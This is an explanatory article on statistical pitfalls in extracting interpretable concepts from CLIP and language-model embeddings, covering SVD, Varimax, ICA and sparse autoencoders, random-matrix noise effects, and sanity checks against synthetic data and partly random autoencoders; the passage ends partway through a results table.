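# Statistical guarantees for extracting concepts from noisy neural embeddings

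## Embeddings, concepts and the methods that extract them

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for finding out what a trained neural network represents. A researcher collects the vectors of numbers that the network computes from its inputs, splits them into components, and looks for a human meaning for each one, such as "dog" or "legal citation". But a decomposition returns components for any set of vectors, and someone who looks for a meaning will often find one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, call this a silent failure, because noise and real structure can both yield components that look interpretable, and the output doesn't show which produced them. Statistical guarantees are attempts to distinguish real structure from noise.

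An embedding is the vector that a network computes from an input. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, is a common source of embeddings. Its ViT-B/32 version turns any picture into 512 numbers, and the larger ViT-L/14 version into 768. A caption becomes a vector of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared by the distance between their vectors. Language models, the other standard source, break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer compute a vector of activations for each token that depends on the text before it. Researchers often study the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

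The entries of these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. One entry may respond to several unrelated attributes, a property known as polysemanticity, so concept extraction looks for directions that combine many entries.

### The factorisation

Stack the embeddings of n inputs into a matrix A, with one row per input and d columns. Most methods approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZYᵀ

The matrix Y has d rows and k columns. Each column is one component, a direction in the embedding space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Z has n rows and k columns and holds the loadings, the amount of each component in each input.

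Suppose a network gives every picture an embedding of three numbers, and take two components, y₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and y₂ = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3).

| Picture | Embedding (row of A) | Loadings (row of Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photo 1 | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Dog, photo 2 | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Beach, photo 1 | (2, 1, −2) | (0, 3) |
| Beach, photo 2 | (2, 1, −2) | (0, 3) |
| Dog on a beach | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3) |

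The last row is 3y₁ + 3y₂. No single entry of the embedding corresponds to "dog". The first entry rises for both dogs and beaches, while the third rises for dogs and falls for beaches, so it is zero when both are in the picture. Real embeddings never fit this exactly. If the last embedding were (3.1, 2.9, 0.1), subtracting the product from it would leave (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), a squared error of 0.03. The reconstruction error is the sum of these squared errors over all inputs.

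Someone has to supply the words "dog" and "beach", usually after looking at the pictures with the highest loadings, because neither matrix contains them. Naming a component this way makes it a concept, and the name could be wrong.

### Four families of methods

According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), most unsupervised methods minimise the same squared reconstruction error and differ only in the constraints they place on the dictionary and the loadings.

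Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the oldest option. It returns the k perpendicular directions that leave the smallest squared error, ordered by how much variation each accounts for. It does not favour directions that a person could name. On the five pictures above, SVD returns y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂ (each scaled to length one), or "dog plus beach" and "dog minus beach". Similarly, in the real-data examples that Zhao and colleagues show from CLIP, one raw SVD component mixes furniture with animals and another mixes screws with knitwear.

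Using a fixed vocabulary as the dictionary avoids the naming problem. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpLiCE, whose dictionary consists of CLIP's own text vectors for 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases. For a picture with embedding z and a vocabulary matrix C, SpLiCE only has to find the loadings, which are the non-negative weights w that minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁. The second term penalises the total weight and so pushes most weights to exactly zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words. Classifiers that used the rebuilt vectors did nearly as well as with the originals, but in cosine similarity the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from a random dictionary.

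Rotation methods rotate the SVD axes within the space they span, so the reconstruction error stays the same. Varimax, which Kaiser proposed for factor analysis in 1958, picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings, summed over components. For each component, this variance is the mean of the fourth powers of the loadings minus the square of their mean square. The total is high when each component has a few large loadings and many near zero. In the example, the total is 32.4 for the SVD axes and 38.9 for the dog and beach axes, so Varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees and finds the two attributes. Whether it finds the true attributes in general depends on conditions on the loadings, including independence. Independent component analysis (ICA), a closely related method, looks for a linear transformation whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Outputs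 are independent when the value of one carries no information about the others.

SVD and its rotations can return at most as many components as the embedding has dimensions, but many researchers suspect that networks represent far more attributes than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer packs in more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works because only a few features are active on any one input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on this idea. An encoder maps an embedding x to a long vector z of latents, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the two usual training methods. One minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. The other, TopK, drops the λ‖z‖₁ penalty and keeps only the K largest latents. SAEs can have many more latents than the embedding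 has dimensions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained most of theirs with 64 latents per embedding dimension and allowed 32 latents to be active at once. SAEs were first used in this field on language models, but Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained them on CLIP and three similar models.

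Squared error, sparsity and independence can all be computed from A, Z and Y. None of these objectives measures whether a component corresponds to anything outside the matrices, because nobody has the true concepts to compare with. A low loss therefore doesn't establish that the components match those concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two features that always occur together in the dataset, which no reconstruction objective can reliably separate without further assumptions.

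### Three things "real" can mean

A researcher who calls a concept real may mean that the pattern is in the data, that the network learned it, or that the network uses it. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A pattern is in the data if the embeddings vary along the direction more than chance would produce, and do so again in a fresh sample. This doesn't show that the network learned the pattern, because text has regularities of its own and an untrained network can preserve some of them in its embeddings. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, then had another language model describe the latents and tested how well the descriptions predicted where each latent was active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models. Claiming that a network learned a pattern therefore requires a comparison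 with an untrained network.

A common way to look for a property in embeddings is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose task required a linguistic property with models whose task did not, and the probes did about equally well on both. An embedding can contain information that the network does not use. Harding's criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), therefore require that the system use the information to perform the task.

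Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by changing the component and checking whether the output changes. Bhalla and colleagues set the weight on "glasses" to zero in SpLiCE's description of celebrity photographs. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This shows what a classifier built on the SpLiCE vectors relies on, not what CLIP does internally. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret, because redundant pathways in a network can make up for whatever the researcher removed (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025).

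Use does not imply learning in the strict sense, so the three claims cannot be ranked with use at the top. A trained network may well rely on a pattern that an untrained copy would also pass along.

### Where the noise comes from

"Noise" refers to several problems that need different remedies. The most familiar is sampling error. A researcher extracts components from a sample of n embeddings the network could produce, and a different sample of n would give slightly different components. More data reduces this difference.

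SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different features, because training starts from random weights and the loss has many local optima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Two runs shared just 30% of their latents. For smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it.

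Isotropic noise is random variation of equal strength in every direction. Statisticians like it because it is easy to reason about, and it serves as a standard model of data with no structure. However, it describes real embeddings poorly. Yu et al. (2026) conclude in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* that a mixture of clusters on a sphere describes CLIP's embeddings more accurately than an isotropic Gaussian does.

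Structured nuisance variation, such as lighting and camera angle in photographs or the choice between synonyms in text, is difficult to handle. It has preferred directions and can recur in every sample and under every seed, so checks designed for the other kinds of noise may miss it. Bhalla and colleagues think that CLIP encodes a good deal of it and blame it for SpLiCE's poor reconstructions. Zhao and colleagues list it among the things their test does not handle. Whether it counts as noise depends on the question, since a photographer would consider lighting a concept.

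### The statistical vocabulary

A null hypothesis is a precise description of the world without the claimed effect. For concept extraction, it might be that the embeddings have no preferred directions, or that the network's weights are random. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a researcher measures structure in the embeddings, repeats the measurement on 999 simulated datasets that satisfy the null, and finds 9 that score at least as high. Counting the real dataset along with the simulated ones, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting a null is evidence only against that null. For example, embeddings with strong preferred directions could still come from a network with random weights.

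A set of concepts is identifiable if the distribution of the data allows only one such set, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the components or flipping a component's sign along with its loadings. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example of how this fails. In it, a feature takes two values, u and v, each half of the time. One explanation is that two concepts occur equally often and each produces its own value. Another is that one concept is present in three quarters of inputs, where it produces u two times out of three and v otherwise, while a different concept accounts for the remaining quarter and always produces v. In this second explanation, part of the variation between u and v is noise. Since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, both explanations give the same data distribution, and no sample, however large, can distinguish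 them.

Concepts are identifiable if only one set of them is consistent with the full data distribution, which would take unlimited data to know exactly. A recovery guarantee is a theorem that a particular algorithm comes close to the true concepts under stated conditions. Even when the concepts are identifiable, an algorithm may return different ones, which is a concern for methods whose results change with the random seed.

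### Spurious concepts and spurious correlations

Spurious concepts are often confused with spurious correlations. A spurious concept is a component that looks meaningful but is an artefact of noise or of the method, or that reflects something other than what its name suggests. A spurious correlation involves a real attribute that happens to predict a label in one dataset. SpLiCE found an example in CIFAR100, a standard collection of small labelled images. "Swimwear" was among the leading concepts for the class "woman", and on inspection at least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis or underclothes, or partially undressed. The swimwear is really in the images, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to recognise women.

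Zhao and colleagues use "spurious concepts" in two senses. In their introduction the phrase means artefacts of noise, and in their experiments it means the backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Removing the background components raised CLIP's lowest accuracy on any group of images from 38.1% to 60.7%. This is good evidence that the components tracked the backgrounds and were therefore not artefacts of noise.

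A spurious correlation in the data can also produce a spurious concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside it. If a researcher then names the resulting direction after the concept, the label is wrong, and more data from the same source would only seem to confirm it.

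## How noise produces components that look meaningful

Spurious concepts can come from misnaming a real direction or from noise. Components produced by noise can explain much of the variance, have a few very large loadings, and be easy to name plausibly. Several mechanisms produce these components, and more data weakens only some of them.

### Rotation leaves the reconstruction unchanged

For any rotation matrix R, the product RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so inserting it between the loadings and the dictionary changes nothing:

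ZYᵀ = Z(RRᵀ)Yᵀ = (ZR)(YR)ᵀ

The rotated loadings ZR and the rotated dictionary YR therefore reconstruct every embedding exactly as well as Z and Y do. Rotating the dog and beach components from the earlier example by about 37 degrees replaces y₁ with 0.8y₁ + 0.6y₂, and y₂ with 0.8y₂ − 0.6y₁.

| Picture | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (both photos) | (3, 0) | (2.4, −1.8) |
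| Beach (both photos) | (0, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Dog on a beach | (3, 3) | (4.2, 0.6) |

The dog photos are still 2.4(0.8y₁ + 0.6y₂) − 1.8(0.8y₂ − 0.6y₁) = 3y₁, and the reconstruction error is zero before and after. The photo of a dog on a beach now has the highest loading on the first component, so someone might call that component "seaside holiday", and the error would give no reason to reject the name.

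With k components, there are k(k − 1)/2 independent angles to choose, or 1,225 for 50 components. SVD chooses them by ordering the directions by variance, which works only when the variances differ. If we delete the dog on a beach from the table, the dog and beach components account for equal variance, so any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is an equally valid solution. Even faint noise in the embeddings is then the only thing that determines which pair SVD returns.

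A preference for sparse loadings can decide between the rotations. The absolute loadings in the table sum to 18 before the rotation and 21.6 after it, so a penalty on their total selects "dog" and "beach". But this helps only if the data contain sparse structure. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the singular vectors of a matrix of Gaussian noise have the same distribution after any rotation. Some rotation will still have the smallest total in a given sample, but only by chance.

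Sparse autoencoders have even more freedom, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can reconstruct the same embedding in many ways. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in the sparsity setting, dictionary size or training schedule produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this lack of identifiability from ordinary estimation error, which more data would reduce.

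### Pure noise has strong and weak components

Researchers often keep the components that account for the most variance. Suppose the embeddings are pure noise, with every entry drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction, but SVD orders components by their sample variance, which differs between directions by chance.

Random matrix theory gives the resulting spread in terms of γ = d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of embeddings. When both are large and γ is below 1, the variances of the components fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², called the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. For CLIP's 512 dimensions and 10,000 embeddings, γ is 0.0512 and the variances run from about 0.60 to 1.50. With 1,000 embeddings, they run from about 0.08 to 2.94, so the strongest component has about 36 times the variance of the weakest,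 even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

The usual significance calculation fails here because it assumes the direction was fixed in advance, whereas the leading component is chosen for its high variance. For a fixed direction, the sample variance at n = 10,000 has a standard error of about √(2/n), or 0.014. By that standard, the leading component's variance of 1.50 is about 35 standard errors above 1 and would wrongly count as overwhelming evidence of structure. Reducing the leading variance of 512-dimensional noise to 1.1 takes roughly 215,000 embeddings.

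A simple rule based on the formula is to keep only the components whose variance exceeds (1 + √γ)². This is sensible when the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, but real embeddings are unlikely to meet those conditions. If the noise is stronger in some directions than others, a noise component can have much higher variance than the bulk. If the noise is correlated, a real signal can also appear among the lower components, where the rule would discard it.

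### Real concepts come out tilted, or not at all

Suppose the embeddings contain one real concept in addition to the noise. The amount of the concept varies from input to input, which adds variance θ along a single direction, so the total variance there is 1 + θ. SVD should find this direction first because it has the largest variance.

It finds it only approximately. In a finite sample, the amount of the concept correlates slightly, by chance, with the noise in each of the other 511 directions. With θ = 1 and n = 10,000, each of these chance covariances is typically about 0.014. Together they have a length of about 0.014 × √511, or 0.32, and they pull the estimated direction sideways by about that much for every unit along the true one. The exact limit for the squared cosine between the true and estimated directions, as d and n grow in proportion, is

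cos² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

if θ is greater than √γ, and zero otherwise. A cosine of 1 means that the directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

| Embeddings (d = 512) | Range of noise variances | Smallest detectable θ | Cosine when θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

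At n = 1,000, the estimated direction is 55 degrees from the true one. The component's sample variance would be about 3.02, which is so near the noise limit of 2.94 that ordinary fluctuations could close the gap.

A tilted component may well get the right name. On new inputs, the loading along the true direction would have a 0.71 correlation with the amount of the concept, because the noise in that direction remains. The correlation falls to 0.69 for a direction estimated from 10,000 embeddings and 0.49 for one estimated from 1,000. Even 0.49 is probably enough to rank real examples of the concept highest. The tilt does more damage when a researcher deletes the component from every embedding to remove the concept, as Zhao and colleagues did with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. This leaves behind a fraction 1 − cos² of the concept's variance, which is about 10% at n = 10,000 and 68% at n =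 1,000.

When θ is at or below √γ, the leading component contains essentially no information about the concept, yet SVD returns one anyway. Exceeding this threshold requires n > d/θ², so a concept half as strong needs four times as much data. For θ = 0.1 and d = 512, the threshold is 51,200 embeddings, and even with 100,000 the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only 0.68. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, obtain the same scaling for data made of two clusters. They also note that SVD can recover a nuisance direction first if it has more variance than the direction of interest. An accurately estimated component could therefore represent a nuisance such as lighting instead of the concept.

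These formulas assume that the noise is equally strong throughout the data. *Asymptotic performance of PCA for high-dimensional heteroscedastic data* (Hong, Balzano and Fessler, 2017) works out what principal component analysis (PCA, which is SVD after subtracting the mean) recovers when the noise level varies. Varying noise seems closer to real embeddings, but applying such results still requires knowing the noise levels.

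### Searching for unusual directions finds them in noise

Besides high variance, a method can look for directions along which the data are non-Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) showed in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. A direction along which the data look clearly non-Gaussian is therefore unusual and perhaps interesting. Projection pursuit searches for such directions. ICA does something very similar, as does Varimax within the span of the leading components.

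A common measure is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, rises when a few values are very large, and falls to its minimum of 1 when the values are split equally between two points. One would expect high kurtosis from a sparse concept, which is absent from most inputs and strong in a few.

High kurtosis can also come from noise alone. If a component points directly at one of n Gaussian embeddings with d = 512 dimensions, that embedding's loading is its own length, about √512 or 22.6, while the other loadings behave like draws from a standard Gaussian. The fourth power of 22.6 is about 262,000, so this one embedding dominates the fourth moment. The kurtosis along this direction is about 116 for 1,000 embeddings, 26 for 10,000 and 5.6 for 100,000. It approaches the Gaussian value of 3 only when n is well above d², which is about 262,000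 here and almost 17 million for a language model with 4,096 dimensions.

For comparison, a real concept present at a fixed strength in 1% of inputs, with θ = 1, has a kurtosis of about 27 along its true direction. At 10,000 embeddings, that is no better than the kurtosis from aiming at one arbitrary noise vector, and at 1,000 it is far lower. Tilt lowers the concept's kurtosis further. Grozavescu and Girolami derive how mixing a Gaussian noise direction into an informative one shrinks the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3). By their formula, the direction that SVD estimates from 1,000 embeddings keeps only about a quarter of the concept's excess, which gives a kurtosis of about 9 on new data. A search for maximum kurtosis over all 512 dimensions would therefore return a direction aimed at a single input instead of the concept.

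Users of ICA in other fields know this artefact well. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, studied artificial signals and magnetic recordings of brain activity. They found that with too few samples or too much noise, ICA produced spike-like signals, close to zero except at one moment. *Revisiting convolutive blind source separation for identifying spiking motor neuron activity* (2025) reports that single-spike sources are common in ICA results because the objective rewards outliers. In the extreme case, a component aligns with a single time frame. Whether the true source scores higher than a spurious one depends on how often it fires, how large the outlier is and which objective the researcher chose. By analogy, a concept that appears in many inputs should be safer from this artefact than one that appears in only a few.

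A spike is easy to recognize because one input has an enormous loading and the rest have almost none. Searching for low kurtosis can produce a more convincing component. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that when the number of pure-noise dimensions is at least n − 1, and n is even, some direction in the noise reaches the minimum kurtosis exactly. After subtracting the mean, n embeddings in general position span n − 1 dimensions, so some direction projects half of them to +1 and the other half to −1. Such a direction exists for any split into equal halves, including a random one. With 512 pictures, each embedded as 512 numbers, a researcher could therefore find a direction that perfectly separates any 256 pictures from the rest, and then look for what those 256 have in common.

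How far does the problem extend when inputs outnumber dimensions? Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, analysed Gaussian data with no structure at all as d and n both grow:

- If d/n grows without limit, some direction makes the data resemble any distribution whatever.
- If d/n settles at a finite positive value, some non-Gaussian shapes remain possible, and which ones depends on the value.
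- If d/n shrinks to zero, every projection becomes Gaussian.

Some of the results extend beyond Gaussian data, and these limits affect ICA in particular. The large number of directions does not, in general, stop efficient algorithms from finding misleading ones. For fixed d/n, *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) describes a class of efficient algorithms and characterises the non-Gaussian projections they can find in pure noise. ICA and Varimax use different algorithms, so the result doesn't establish exactly what they would find.

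The last case on the list does not rule out high kurtosis in a large dataset, such as the value of 26 at n = 10,000, where d/n is only 0.05. Bickel and colleagues compare whole distributions, which barely change when one point in 10,000 moves, but the fourth moment can depend almost entirely on that point. A histogram of the loadings could therefore look Gaussian apart from one distant value, while the kurtosis is high enough to look like a strong discovery.

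Bickel and colleagues identify an exception. If the search covers only sparse projections, which combine just a few of the d variables, every projection of the noise becomes Gaussian. This exception requires sparsity in the dictionary, whereas Varimax and sparse autoencoders encourage sparsity in the loadings, which even a component aimed at a single input has to an extreme degree. Restricting the dictionary would also suit embeddings poorly, since their individual entries rarely mean anything on their own.

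Searching fewer dimensions helps. If a researcher keeps 50 components of the noise and searches only among their rotations, a direction aimed at a typical input has a kurtosis of about 3.2 at n = 10,000, down from 26. But the first step may discard the concept. Grozavescu and Girolami measured this trade-off on simulated clusters by raising the strength of the signal until each procedure came within 15 degrees of the right answer. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, using PCA to find a subspace that contained the signal required a strength of 2.20, while a kurtosis search that was given the subspace required 0.92. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, PCA required only 0.22, while the kurtosis search required 0.49. So when dimensions are many and samples few, choosing which components to keep can be harder than rotating them afterwards. The point where PCA becomes the easier step varied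 greatly with the success criterion and the shape of the data, so it is a poor basis for a rule of thumb.

Holding out half of the embeddings can reveal that a direction was fitted to noise in the other half, because its kurtosis will be near 3 in the held-out half. But as Grozavescu and Girolami stress, this detects the failure without fixing it, because the held-out half does not supply the right direction.

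### Smooth noise produces waves

The calculations so far treat each input as an independent draw. Many embeddings come in a sequence, such as those of video frames or successive tokens in a document, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. When noise has this property, the components PCA finds in it look much more regular.

Suppose each of the embedding's 512 entries follows its own random walk, with independent Gaussian noise added at each step. This process has no cycles or stages. PCA finds the pattern of loadings over time that accounts for the most variance. Neighbouring embeddings are similar, so their loadings should be similar too, and the loadings must sum to zero because PCA subtracts the mean. The best such pattern is half a cosine wave, high at the start and low at the end. The next pattern must be perpendicular to the first and otherwise as smooth as possible, which makes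 it a full wave. Each later component adds another half wave.

For a long random walk, component number j accounts for a share 6/(π²j²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The first two components therefore capture about three quarters of the variance, even in 512 dimensions. Plotting one against the other gives a clean arch, because they follow cos x and cos 2x, and cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. A researcher might name the components "beginning versus end" and "middle versus extremes" and conclude that the network tracks its progress through the document.

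Shinn (2023) described this effect as phantom oscillations. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) observe that results that look simple and intuitive can mislead, because dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features of the data. These features need not match the most intuitive explanation.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the 61% and 15% shares of variance do not depend on the length of the walk. In independent noise, by contrast, the spread of variances narrows as n grows. A second random walk would appear to replicate the first to someone who compared only the plots, because its loadings would trace the same waves over time, even though the directions in embedding space would be unrelated. A process that really moves through stages can also produce an arch, so the shape alone cannot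 distinguish such a process from a random walk.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can also produce spurious components. Särelä and Vigário found that when slow fluctuations dominate the data, with power inversely proportional to frequency, these components are broad bumps rather than spikes. They consider bumps a more severe problem than spikes and argue that the problem has no solution within the strict ICA model. In embeddings of a long document, a bump would be a component active throughout one passage and nowhere else, which is also what a real topic looks like.

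### Every direction has top examples and a best caption

To name each of these components, Zhao and colleagues look for a theme in the inputs with the highest loadings. They also project the CLIP embeddings of a pool of written descriptions onto the component and keep the descriptions that score highest. Both methods always return an answer, because some inputs and descriptions will score highest along any direction.

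Even a random direction can have top pictures that share a theme. For a direction chosen uniformly at random, the loadings of two inputs have a correlation equal to the cosine between their embeddings, so pictures that the network places close together tend to have similar loadings. Among 10,000 pictures, the highest loading will be roughly 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a place in the top nine requires about 3.1. A picture whose embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with that of the top picture has an expected loading of about 3.5 standard deviations, which is above the threshold for the top nine. If the top picture is a photo of a sailing boat and the dataset contains several similar photos, the top nine may well be mostly sailing boats. The network does represent a real similarity between those pictures, but the direction has no special connection with sailing. A different dataset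 could give the same direction a different theme. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists illusions of this general sort, at the level of single neurons, among its documented failures.

The nine pictures also show only the inputs at the component's extreme, whereas the decomposition uses its loadings on all 10,000. A name that fits all nine could therefore fail to describe the next thousand.

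A rough calculation shows how well the best caption should match a meaningless component by chance. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random direction in 512 dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512, or about 0.044. The largest of 3,000 independent draws from a Gaussian is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 3,000 random captions should have a cosine of about 0.16 with the component. That is far below a perfect match of 1 but well above the typical caption's cosine, and a researcher who sees only the best caption cannot tell that it matched by chance. Expanding the pool to 15,000 captions raises the expected best cosine only to about 0.17, but it may still make the components' names more persuasive, because the best caption can be more specific.

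The calculation assumes that captions point in independent, uniformly random directions, but real captions don't. Many resemble each other, so 3,000 captions give a random direction fewer than 3,000 independent chances of a match, which lowers its expected best match. Components extracted from image embeddings aren't uniformly random either, because they lie where the pictures vary most. Captions of similar pictures probably vary there too, which would raise the expected best match. The figure of 0.16 is therefore an illustration, not a threshold to apply to CLIP. Scoring random directions within the space of the retained components against the same captions would give a more useful baseline.

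Agreement between the two naming methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors. A direction that ranks pictures of sailing boats highly will also tend to rank the caption "a photo of a sailing boat" highly, even if the direction came from noise.

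## Running the method on synthetic data and random networks

Top examples and captions can make even a random direction look meaningful, so a better check is to rerun the whole pipeline where the right answer is known. A sound method should recover the features used to build a synthetic dataset. It should also score much lower on a null control, which is data or a network that lacks what the method claims to find, than on the real data or network. Researchers have run both checks mainly on SAEs, and several standard quality scores stayed high when the decomposition was wrong.

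### Synthetic features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated embeddings from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, and each embedding was a sum of about 20 of them in slightly varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, matching the data. Besides TopK, they used BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others; JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

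The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the embeddings from their average)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average embedding. Because the true features were known, Korznikov and colleagues could also measure recovery by finding the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with each feature.

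When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a second version of the data, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. This is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

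These percentages count every feature equally, although half of the features are active on fewer than one input in 2,200. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. So TopK may have found nearly everything that matters for a typical input. But someone searching for a rare concept, such as an unusual kind of dangerous request, would probably not find it with any of the four.

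A dictionary can explain most of the variance without containing the true features, as a rough calculation with random directions shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the embedding's projection onto that direction removes 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If we repeat this on the remainder until we have used 20 directions, we remove 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%, even if each step removes only 8% of what is left. An SAE's encoder selects its latents in a single pass, which works less well, but training also adapts the directions to the data. A wrong dictionary can therefore easily reach an explained variance of 0.71.

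Korznikov and colleagues found a similar mismatch on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. BatchTopK with 100 active latents and TopK with 20 explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.891 and 0.897. But the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.644 for TopK.

SAEs work on some synthetic data. Heap and colleagues generated 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and a standard SAE recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension instead of two, to match the size of dictionaries that researchers use in practice. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real network. TopK's advantage did not carry over to language models in their later experiments, so its success on synthetic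 data doesn't show which SAE to use.

Better reconstruction can accompany less reliable latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89 in their largest dictionary. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average rate of staying active across dictionary sizes fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Small shifts in ranking seem to explain much of this loss, because the latents that dropped out were mostly just above the cutoff. The drop rate was 94.1% for activations nearest the cutoff and 0.6% for those farthest above it. Some rare latents may also track wording, which a paraphrase is supposed to change.

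### SAEs with random parts

Real embeddings don't come with a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. Each latent in an SAE has two directions. The encoder direction determines which inputs activate the latent, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
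- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

They trained the SAEs on activations from layers 12 and 19 of the language model Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 32 latents per embedding dimension, for a total of 73,728 for Gemma.

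Besides explained variance, they compared three scores. For auto-interpretability, a language model described each of 200 latents from its top examples. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other text sequences activated the latent, and the score was its accuracy. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without an attribute, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. For causal editing, they transferred latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others.

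The table covers BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Each cell lists the results for Gemma layer 12, Gemma layer 19 and Llama layer 16, in that order.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85, 0.89, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.72, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79, 0.81, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.51, 0.52 |
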